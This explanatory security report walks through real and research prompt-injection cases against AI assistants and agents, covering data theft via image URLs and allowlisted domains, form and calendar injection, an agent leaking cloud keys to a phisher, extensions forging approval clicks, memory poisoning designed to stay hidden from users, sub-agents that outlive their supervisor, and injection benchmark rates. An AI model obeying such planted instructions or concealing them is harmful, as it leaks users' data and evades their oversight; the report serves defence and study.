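Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring, completed the repairs on its own servers in May, and published the vulnerability on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because the product was in everyday use, not because of any theft. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and it was well placed to check because its own services handled every step before the attacker's server.

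Blocking external images, and with them the data's way out, would probably have been the easiest way to stop this attack. A filter has to handle every way of phrasing a request, but the program that displays answers only has to block images from other sources, which few answers about leave policy need.

### Public forms as the entrance

A company's contact form has to stay open to strangers, even if the company tightens its mail filter. ForcedLeak was a vulnerability, now patched, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Attackers could exploit it through such a form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature stores what visitors type into a form on the company's website as a sales lead, a record of a possible customer.

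Noma Security, which found the flaw, put instructions in the form, where they were saved to the database and stayed until an employee asked the agent about that lead. In the version that Willison (2025) reproduces, two harmless questions come before a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The agent was then instructed to add an image to its answer, with those addresses in the image's URL.

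Salesforce also had a content security policy that limited which domains images could load from. One allowed domain had belonged to a trusted service, but its registration had expired and nobody had removed it from the policy. The researchers registered the domain, so the browser would send the stolen addresses to them without blocking the request.

Noma reported the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.4, on 28 July 2025, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send out. Noma published its findings on 25 September, and no victims are known. Hackread also passes on advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions. This is worth doing even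 after the fix, which restricts where agents can send data but doesn't remove any planted text from the database.

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both sent data out through domains on a trusted list. Microsoft's list included a service that would forward a request to anyone, and Salesforce's included a domain that anyone could buy. Willison warns in *The Summer of Johann* that an entry covering a cloud provider's entire domain leaves another gap, because any customer, including the attacker, can set up a server there. The protection such a list gives depends on knowing who controls each domain and what its server does with requests, both of which can change after the list is written.

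CVE-2026-21520, a patched vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, also involved a form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found it in agents that process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Text in a form field could override the agent's instructions. Adversa AI, which assesses the security of AI products, reports in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* that the data then left through an email tool connected to the agent, and that the platform's controls detected the theft but did not block it.

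The agent was using an email tool its builder had given it, so a list of trusted image sources would have made no difference here. The useful controls are limiting who can receive the agent's mail and having a person approve each message. Capsule also found a form-based flaw in Agentforce. After the flaw was disclosed in April 2026, Salesforce made human confirmation the default when agents act by email, according to the news site Claw Times.

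Capsule reported the Copilot Studio flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5. Claw Times says the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but no stronger source confirms this. Claw Times may have misread the finding that the controls detected the original attack without stopping it. No victims are known.

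The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category defined by the failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command. Ordinary English typed into a form field contains no such elements, so the remedy this category implies, neutralising them, does not exist for this kind of flaw.

### Calendar invitations and links

Calendars are designed to accept invitations from outsiders, and anyone who knows an address can usually send one. Microsoft cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which an invitation contains hostile instructions, and Gemini reads them when the user asks an innocuous question. The instructions enter and are retrieved in much the same way as in EchoLeak, but an attacker may find it easier to predict what will be retrieved from a calendar than from a mailbox. A question about today's meetings will retrieve today's invitations, so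 the attacker doesn't need to write a long email that covers every topic.

Microsoft's one-sentence account omits what Gemini did next, the date, and any severity score, fix or victim. The case is best treated as a researcher's demonstration. It supports the claim that an invitation can carry instructions into the model's context, but not any particular estimate of the damage.

In Microsoft's hypothetical scenario of the finance analyst and the doctored link, by contrast, the attack gets through entry and retrieval but has no private data to use and needs no exit. The summary is slanted, but nothing is sent or changed, so a list of trusted domains or an approval step for outgoing messages would not stop it.

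A similar attack is far more dangerous when the assistant can read private data. SearchLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search, also began with words in a link. Copilot treated the search query in the link's address as the user's own request. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, one click was enough for an attacker to extract emails, security codes and files without the user noticing. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it (CVE-2026-42824). The analyst's tool also treated part of a web address as something the user had said, but it produced only a bad summary because it had less access.

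### A phishing email with nothing hidden

In all these attacks except the doctored links, the planted text was meant to go unnoticed until the model read it. The data-security company Varonis (2026) tested whether an agent would fall for the kind of email that has deceived people for decades. Its researchers built an agent named Pinchy on OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, and put it through four phishing simulations, which they published on 9 June 2026.

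Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, reports that testers connected Pinchy to a Gmail inbox and gave it invented company data. They used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions, one generic and one strict.

Pinchy recognised a fake gift card link and a malicious application that asked for access through OAuth. But when an outsider pretended to be a colleague, Pinchy handed over keys to the company's Amazon cloud account, login details for databases and an export of records on 247 customers. The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* attributes this to a failure to verify who was asking. This was a researcher's demonstration with fake data, so it harmed no one, and it has no severity score.

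Pinchy caught emails with a bad link or an application that requested too much access, which the model could recognize as suspicious from the email itself. It obeyed emails with requests that would be normal from a colleague, such as one for a customer list. Whether such a request is safe depends on who sent it, and the model cannot determine that from the email's text. The same problem arises in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example, which includes a claim that the department head had approved the refund.

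The email fits the definition of prompt injection that Siu, He and colleagues use, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and led to an action that did not serve the user's task. Some readers may object that it contained no trick aimed at a model, and for that reason a filter looking for hidden or strange text would find little. There was no single bug to patch, and four simulations cannot show how often such an email would work, but they do show where a conventional check belongs. Software can compare the sender's verified address with the staff directory before the agent replies with anything confidential, and it can deny the agent any access to cloud keys.

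### A forged click in place of planted text

An attacker can sometimes start a task without supplying any instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One involved poisoned memory, a form of persistent misuse. Another, by Manifold Security, involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages and act in the user's accounts.

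The attack requires a second, malicious extension that can run scripts on the Claude website. Claude for Chrome watches that site for clicks on a particular button, which specifies one of nine fixed tasks by number. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. The malicious extension could therefore create the button, assign it a task and click it.

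Anthropic had introduced the fixed list in May in response to ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let other extensions send Claude any text they liked. The list did stop the attacker from choosing the words. Manifold still classes its attack as indirect prompt injection, but that is a loose use of the term, since the instructions were Anthropic's own and nothing was hidden in content the model read. The attack more closely resembles the one by impostors who wrote to ServiceNow's agents under an administrator's name, because in both cases the software accepted someone else's action as the user's. Better model training would not help, and the attack worked with all three available Claude models.

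Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 in the default mode, where the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, and at 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on. It reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report, saying that the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July, found the same code, and reported on 14 July that there was still no patch. This was a researcher's demonstration with no known victims, and it stopped short of a full theft. The published account explains how a task starts and what it reads, but not how the results would reach the attacker.

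In the default mode, safety depends entirely on the approval box, and a later demonstration shows how such a box can fail. Forever Security, which protects workplace computers, tested Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to the Claude program on a desktop computer. It found that a malicious extension on the Claude website could also send tasks this way. The model did not immediately install an unfamiliar software package, but it proceeded after a follow-up message written as if by the user. The approval requests then appeared on the page the extension controlled, and the extension's script clicked "Allow" each time. The package opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs.

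The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported on 6 November that the method still worked and that the researchers knew of no real attacks. Anthropic had told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. An approval step is useful only if it appears where the attacker cannot click it, and neither Dispatch nor the ServiceNow agents met this condition.

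The problem affects more than one company. In September, Forever Security demonstrated that a single extension could take over AI features in five browser products and direct the agent in four of them (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026). Google and Microsoft had fixed the flaws in Chrome and Edge, which had severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2, while those in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome had received no public identifier. All of these attacks need a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to achieve than sending an email, so controlling which extensions employees may install is a defence at the entry stage.

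### Who may receive the output

The ways data leaves the application are easy to overlook, because few of them look like sending anything. A link can carry data in its address to the attacker when someone clicks it, and an image address can do the same as soon as the browser loads the image. Emails and chat messages are more obvious. An agent can also write the data to a record that other people read, such as a support ticket or a shared document, where the attacker can open it later.

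Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to leak data. An agent that can read web pages can leak data even if it has no permission to write or send anything, because each request sends the full address to the receiving server, and a planted instruction can put data in that address. A failed request can also leak data, because a computer has to look up the domain name before loading a page, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. If the name contains a stolen password, the owner receives it.

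Access checks miss these leaks because they answer a narrower question. Let A(d) be the set of people allowed to read an item d, u the user, and R everyone who can see the output, including the owner of any server it reaches. An ordinary access check tests whether

u ∈ A(d)

A leak is impossible only if

R ⊆ A(d)

When the assistant answers only the user, R contains only u, and the two conditions are the same. In EchoLeak, the image added the attacker to R. The first condition still held but the second did not, so a permission system could have worked correctly while the data leaked. Okta's rule for shared Slack channels applies the second condition, with the channel's members as R.

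Applying the second condition strictly would block a good deal of legitimate work. The hotel has no right to read the company's mailbox, but an employee may want the assistant to send the hotel a booking reference from an internal email. People with access to information are often allowed to share some of it, and the assistant is useful partly because it can do this for them. The software therefore has to check whether the user, or a rule set by the organisation, chose this recipient for this information. A mailbox's access list doesn't record this, and the model's account of what the user wanted is unreliable once the context contains a stranger's text.

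## Misuse that persists in memory, passes between agents or uses stolen tokens

Ending a conversation with a misbehaving assistant clears the model's context, including any text a stranger put there. It does not delete notes the assistant has saved, stop work it has passed to another agent, or revoke a credential that someone has copied.

### False memories

Many assistants keep notes between conversations about things such as a user's contacts, habits and current projects. OpenClaw stores them in text files, some of which it loads into the context for every task. Other systems keep them in a database and retrieve the ones that resemble the current request, much as Copilot searches mail. A planted instruction can therefore tell the assistant to change its notes instead of taking an immediate action. No data leaves at that point, so a control on outgoing data has nothing to block.

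*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives a simple example in which an outsider's email says that a colleague has a new address, and the agent saves it. Later the user asks the agent to write to that colleague, and the message goes to the attacker. By then the email is no longer in the agent's context. The request came from the user and the address came from the agent's own notes, so deleting the email would not help. In tests of 16 such scenarios on five agent designs, the agents saved the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

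In July, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published a more demanding version in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, in which the attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. They trained a small language model to write the email by testing its attempts on a simulated personal agent. The model earned a higher reward when the false note reached a file the agent always loads, and when the agent's reply to the user didn't mention the note.

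The researchers then tried the emails on 56 new cases. Each began with an inbox containing one malicious email among ordinary ones, and ended with the user asking a question in a new conversation. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the note, its reply did not reveal the attack, and the note changed its later behaviour. Attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.5% of cases when it checked the inbox on a schedule, and in 75.0% when a user asked it to. The figures for an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6 were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model.

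Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and drew their test cases from the 108 in which a false note, inserted directly into OpenClaw's memory, changed what GPT-5.4 did. The 87.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often any false memory would work. The test also began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could have stopped it. This second limitation may matter less than it seems. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a July paper, without naming it, in which the emails passed normal spam filters and the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases. All of these attacks were researchers' demonstrations.

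When the user's request also told OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, the attack's rate of complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the reply usually exposed the attack. The agent still saved the false note in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and remove the note. A scheduled check may not produce a reply for the user to read.

Results vary widely between models and attacks. In a controlled study, *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) combined a single reusable template with different false memories and placed it in documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of 200 tests when the memory was meant to affect an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues' emails, however, deceived Sonnet 4.6 in most cases during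 a scheduled check. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but resisting a fixed template is poor evidence that a model is safe against an attacker who can practise.

Pulipaka and colleagues report that the complete attack chain, from planting the memory to producing the behaviour the attacker wanted, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of their behavioural tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two agents.

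The complete-chain tests used a separate program to manage memory. Such a program reads the conversation and selects what to keep, sometimes after the assistant has answered. It may therefore save the false memory after the user has noticed something odd and closed the conversation.

### Deciding what an agent may remember

Torres and colleagues propose checking each note before the agent saves it. Under the middle of their three policies, a language model gives the note four scores between 0 and 1: *o* for how trustworthy its origin is, *r* for its reliability, *u* for its future usefulness and *t* for how much its type resembles an instruction. Ordinary code then calculates

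U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the note only if U, its usefulness, is above 0.4 and V, its vulnerability, is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the code rejects it.

The colleague's false address would be more likely to be saved. The policy scores contact information at t = 0.1, so V cannot exceed 0.1 whoever sent it. If the model rates the address as essential for future work (u = 1) but completely unreliable (r = 0), U is 0.6 and the agent saves it. Although a new address is worded as a fact, it determines where the user's mail goes.

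The strictest policy includes a check for whether a note could redirect communications, and another check screens notes when the agent retrieves them. Either could catch the false address. Torres and colleagues report that their defence greatly reduces successful attacks while keeping the agents useful. But for contact and payment details, a rule requiring confirmation through a channel other than the email itself would be easier to trust than a score.

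When several people share an agent's memory, an attack through one of them can affect the others. Suppose a team's agent keeps one set of notes for everyone. A stranger's email to a trainee could lead the agent to save a false payment rule, which it would then apply when the finance director asks for help. The director can make payments, though the trainee may not be able to. Closing the trainee's session or account would not remove the rule. Zhang and colleagues tested only single-user agents, so their success rates do not measure this kind of spread. They cite earlier work on shared agents, in which one legitimate user plants memories that affect others.

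### How a read-only task becomes a payment

An agent can also pass on a problem when it delegates. In a constructed example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message containing a stranger's request for a payment. It passes the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

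The restriction was lost because it existed only as words in the first agent's context. Agents usually give their sub-agents a shortened description of the job, and a limit that seems irrelevant to the next step is easy to leave out. Surapani and colleagues argue for a structured record that travels with the task and states the permitted operations, objects, recipients, period and number of further handovers. If Sₖ is the set of actions allowed to the agent at step k, each handover should satisfy

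Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ

so that authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. In the invoice example, the first set contains only reading and the second contains paying as well.

Some credentials can enforce this rule. Any holder of a macaroon, a type of token, can add restrictions to it, but no holder can remove them. The coordinating agent could give the finance agent a copy of its own token restricted to reading, and the payment service would reject payment requests made with that copy. This works only if the service can interpret the restrictions and the finance agent has no stronger credential of its own to use instead.

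*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tested the effect of narrowing tokens by simulating a system with 8,100 possible actions and letting an attacker take over a sub-agent in 2,000 randomised scenarios. When every agent shared one broad token, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions. When a separate broker program issued a narrower token at each handover and checked every tool call, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product of this kind, and the result follows almost directly from the design, since the broker allows exactly the actions listed for the sub-task. The comparison is still useful because the number of actions an attacker can reach under the broker does not depend on the size of the system, while under a shared token it grows with every tool a company adds.

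The same paper tested LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited a sub-agent's authority by default. Developers can add such limits, but they have to know that the limits are missing.

Narrowing would not have protected a user who had asked the agents to *pay* the invoices, because the payment would be within the scope of the task and only the payee would be wrong.

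The authority at the end of a chain can also grow after the user has agreed to it. The Next Web reports that the security firm PromptArmor studied the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found that 931 of 2,517 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. About two in five of the Claude connectors called other AI services, so a request may pass through agents the user has never heard of.

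### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping the coordinating agent does not necessarily stop the agents it has started. Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent can have its own memory and credentials and may run as a separate process on another machine. If an operator shuts down the coordinating agent halfway through the invoice task, the finance agent may still have its instructions and a working token, which would let it finish the payment.

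A token's expiry limits how long it can be misused, but a short payment task takes only seconds. A better design links each sub-agent's credential to the one it came from, so that revoking one also disables any derived from it. In one of their tests, Dantuluri and Sundi revoked a token, and the broker then refused another token derived from it. This works only for calls that go through the broker, so a finance agent with its own API key would be unaffected by the revocation.

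The chain may also extend beyond the organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can act alone on the whole system only in the first case. If the finance agent belongs to a supplier, the customer can withdraw its own credentials and data but needs the supplier's help to stop the agent.

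### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

In the Cline incident of February 2026, an injection led to a stolen credential. The attack harmed developers by installing software they had not asked for on their computers.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers used Anthropic's Claude to sort new GitHub issues, the public bug reports and requests that anyone can post to a project. The software copied each issue's title into the model's prompt, and the model could run commands on the machine that handled the job. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the resulting weakness privately at the start of January and described it publicly on 9 February.

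In Khan's account, a stranger's issue title could lead the model to install a package of the stranger's choosing, and that package could run code. The sorting job did not have the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a build cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that produced nightly releases. The stranger's code could replace files in that cache. When the release job next ran, it would load the altered files and run them with access to the publishing tokens.

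Cline removed the vulnerable sorting job on the day Khan published. It also tried to replace its credentials, but by its own account it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The release had an added instruction to install OpenClaw.

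The release was available for about eight hours before Cline withdrew it, and it had about 4,000 downloads. This figure doesn't measure how many computers were affected, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package repeatedly. OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the release was unchanged, but an attacker with the same token could have added something far more harmful.

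By 17 February, only cancelling the right token would have prevented the release. The model that read the issues was no longer running, so filtering issue titles or improving Claude could not have helped. Cline has since moved its npm publishing to short-lived credentials that its build system obtains for each release, so there is no long-lived publishing token to steal.

### Salesloft Drift: delegated access without a prompt

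Stolen delegated access can do more damage than any known prompt injection, even when the attack involves no model. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat tool for company websites owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce through OAuth so that it could record conversations with potential buyers. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. Known victims include the security companies Cloudflare and Zscaler.

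Salesloft's later investigation found that the attackers had got into the company's GitHub account months earlier, and from there into the cloud systems where Drift kept its customers' tokens. They did this without typing anything into Drift's chatbot. The tokens Salesforce received were valid and belonged to an application that each customer had approved. Customers' passwords and two-factor login gave no protection, because each token was proof that the customer had already logged in.

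Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which stopped the exports, but the data already stolen was still dangerous. The attackers had searched it for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets that people had pasted into support cases, and each of these would keep working until its owner replaced it.

In both cases an attacker obtained a valid token, but the defences have little in common. Cline could have prevented the theft by keeping untrusted text away from a model that could run commands, or by separating the sorting job's cache from the release job's. The useful precautions for Drift's customers were to give the integration access to less data, restrict the network addresses from which its tokens would work, and watch for unusually large exports. A company that reviewed its AI applications only for prompt injection would have missed the risk from Drift.

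### Control of the agent itself

An attacker who can change an agent does not need to trick it or copy its token. According to July 2026 findings on Google's and OpenAI's agent builders, permission to edit or create an agent can give an attacker control of what that agent can reach.

Because the platform stores the builder's connections, someone who can rewrite the agent's standing instructions or add a tool can use those connections without seeing the credentials. The right to edit an agent therefore gives as much access as the most powerful connection attached to it, although a company may treat editing an agent like editing a shared document. The change also affects every later conversation, so ending one conversation doesn't stop the misuse. The administrator has to disable the agent, remove the editor's rights and restore an earlier version.

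### A catalogue of attack patterns

The last column of the table gives the access to cut off first. Where something persists, it will still need separate repair.

| Pattern | Who supplies the text | Authority used | What persists | Cut off first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach through a shared account | The user | The application's service account | The missing check | The tool that reaches the data |
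| Overreach through a builder's login | A colleague | The builder's stored connection | The connection | That connection |
| Bargaining for a better price | A customer | The agent's right to edit records | The altered record | The editing tool |
| Impersonation | An impostor | The victim's account or rights | New logins or administrator accounts | The channel that accepted the impostor |
| Oversharing | The user | The user's own rights | Loose file permissions | Access to the exposed folder |
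| Planted instruction that steals data | An outsider, by email, form or invitation | The user's or agent's access | The planted text | The way out, such as external images or email |
| Plain phishing of an agent | An outsider posing as a colleague | The agent's access to mail and files | Any disclosed passwords or keys | The agent's outgoing mail |
| Slanted summary | The sender of a doctored link | None | The reader's mistaken belief | The link |
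| Forged click or approval | A malicious browser extension | The user's signed-in session | The extension | The extension |
| Poisoned memory | An outsider, or another user of a shared agent | The rights of whoever uses the agent later | The false note | The agent's use of saved memory |
| Lost scope between agents | An outsider, through the first agent | The second agent's credential | Tasks already handed over | The second agent's credential |
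| Orphaned sub-agent | Whoever influenced the original task | The sub-agent's own token | The running process | The sub-agent's token |
| Token theft through injection (Cline) | An outsider, in a public issue | The build system, then the publishing token | The copied token and altered cache | The publishing token |
| Token theft without injection (Drift) | Nobody | The integration's OAuth tokens | Secrets in the exported data | Every token issued to the integration |
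| Rewritten agent | Someone with editing rights | Every connection the agent has | The altered agent | The agent itself |

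## How often models and filters stop injected instructions

A planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it, and developers now publish how often that happens. In several tests, the best models of 2026 follow fewer than 1% of planted instructions. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, still failed in about a third of the scenarios in a coding test that gave the attacker 200 tries at each. Anyone choosing a failure rate for a response plan needs to know what each percentage measures.

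### What counts as a successful attack

A test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, with a planted instruction, such as forwarding the messages to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, used two definitions of a successful attack. An automated attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction, but a human competitor's attack succeeded only if the agent also finished the user's task.

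Some tests count an attempted action as a successful attack, while others count only a completed one. Suppose the model writes a tool call that would send data to the attacker, but the mail service rejects it. A test that checks the model's output would count this as a successful attack, but a test that checks the outbox would not. Checking the output is the better way to measure the model, while checking the outbox is the better way to measure the whole application. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, a developer's report on a new model, includes browser tests in which a program checked inside the test environment whether each injection had worked.

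The number of attempts also matters. In the coding test, 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure is more useful to a company worried about a single mass-mailed attack, and the second to one worried about a determined attacker.

Results also depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt by revising the text after seeing how the target responds. Fixed tests only replay a stored set of attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method in which one model proposes an injection, gets a score for how close it came to working, and tries again. Google then tests the finished injection on many conversations, since a real attacker would not know what the user was discussing.

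### Training the model and screening what it reads

One of developers' two main defences against injected instructions is to train the model to ignore them, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". The company used an automated attacker to generate effective injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini on those examples to ignore the injection and carry out the user's original request.

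They tested the trained model with adaptive attacks, including Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which generates many candidate texts, discards the failures and develops the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Training greatly reduced the success rate, but the attack still worked more than half the time.

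The other defence is a classifier, a separate program that screens text for injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists classifiers among the protections Google added around Gemini, along with removing suspicious links and asking users to confirm actions. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. Some Anthropic products also have an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

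Both defences did badly in adaptive tests in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes attacks on twelve published defences, including specially trained models and screening classifiers. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the failure rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. A defence can recognise the attacks in a fixed collection and still fail against new ones. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way, because it didn't resemble the injections the classifier had been trained to catch.

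Anthropic's 2026 results are much better. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
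| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards, and the browser test used auto mode. Most of the improvement in coding and computer use came from the newer model. In the browser test, most of it came from auto mode, since auto mode had already cut the rate for the older Opus 4.8 to 0.08%.

Probes alone gave less consistent protection. They cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. With Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the success rate in coding barely changed (0.45% without probes, 0.41% with them), and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11.

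These tests differed in difficulty. In the computer-use tests, the attacking program practised directly on the test scenarios. In the coding tests, it practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models. An attacker who could practise against Opus 5 might do better. The browser attacks came from professional testers, in environments Anthropic had kept out of training.

### Results from competitions and other developers

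*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public test of that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. On a selected set of the attacks, most models failed nearly 100% of the time within ten tries. Anthropic has since stopped reporting the benchmark built from that test because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

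*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect attacks, which had to manipulate the agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

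Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, worked with British and American government institutes and several developers on a follow-up benchmark of 28 new scenarios. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic ran it on its own models without extra safeguards and on competitors' public services, which may have had some. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time.

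OpenAI's own tests and the Gray Swan benchmark rank the three GPT-5.6 models differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the lowest rate of the three. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was the weakest, failing 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, while Terra failed 30.4% of the time. A buyer who chose a model based on a small difference in either test could easily choose the wrong one.

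OpenAI also reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. That figure is weak evidence that a mail assistant is safe, because the hostile text reaches a mail assistant through a tool.

Newer models have mostly continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models matter too, because many applications use them for routine work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive jobs.

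However, a newer model is not always safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the May release of Opus 4.8 reports that it was less robust than the model it replaced, although added safeguards closed the gap. Customers may also get an answer from a model they didn't choose. With Claude Fable 5.1, a blocking classifier can pass a request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 includes this fallback in its injection tests. Developers should also include the fallback when they test their own applications for injection.

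### What repetition does to a small failure rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average is one success per 1,000 attempts, but some runs of 1,000 contain several and others none. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts at 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

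Measured attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the measured 20.0%.

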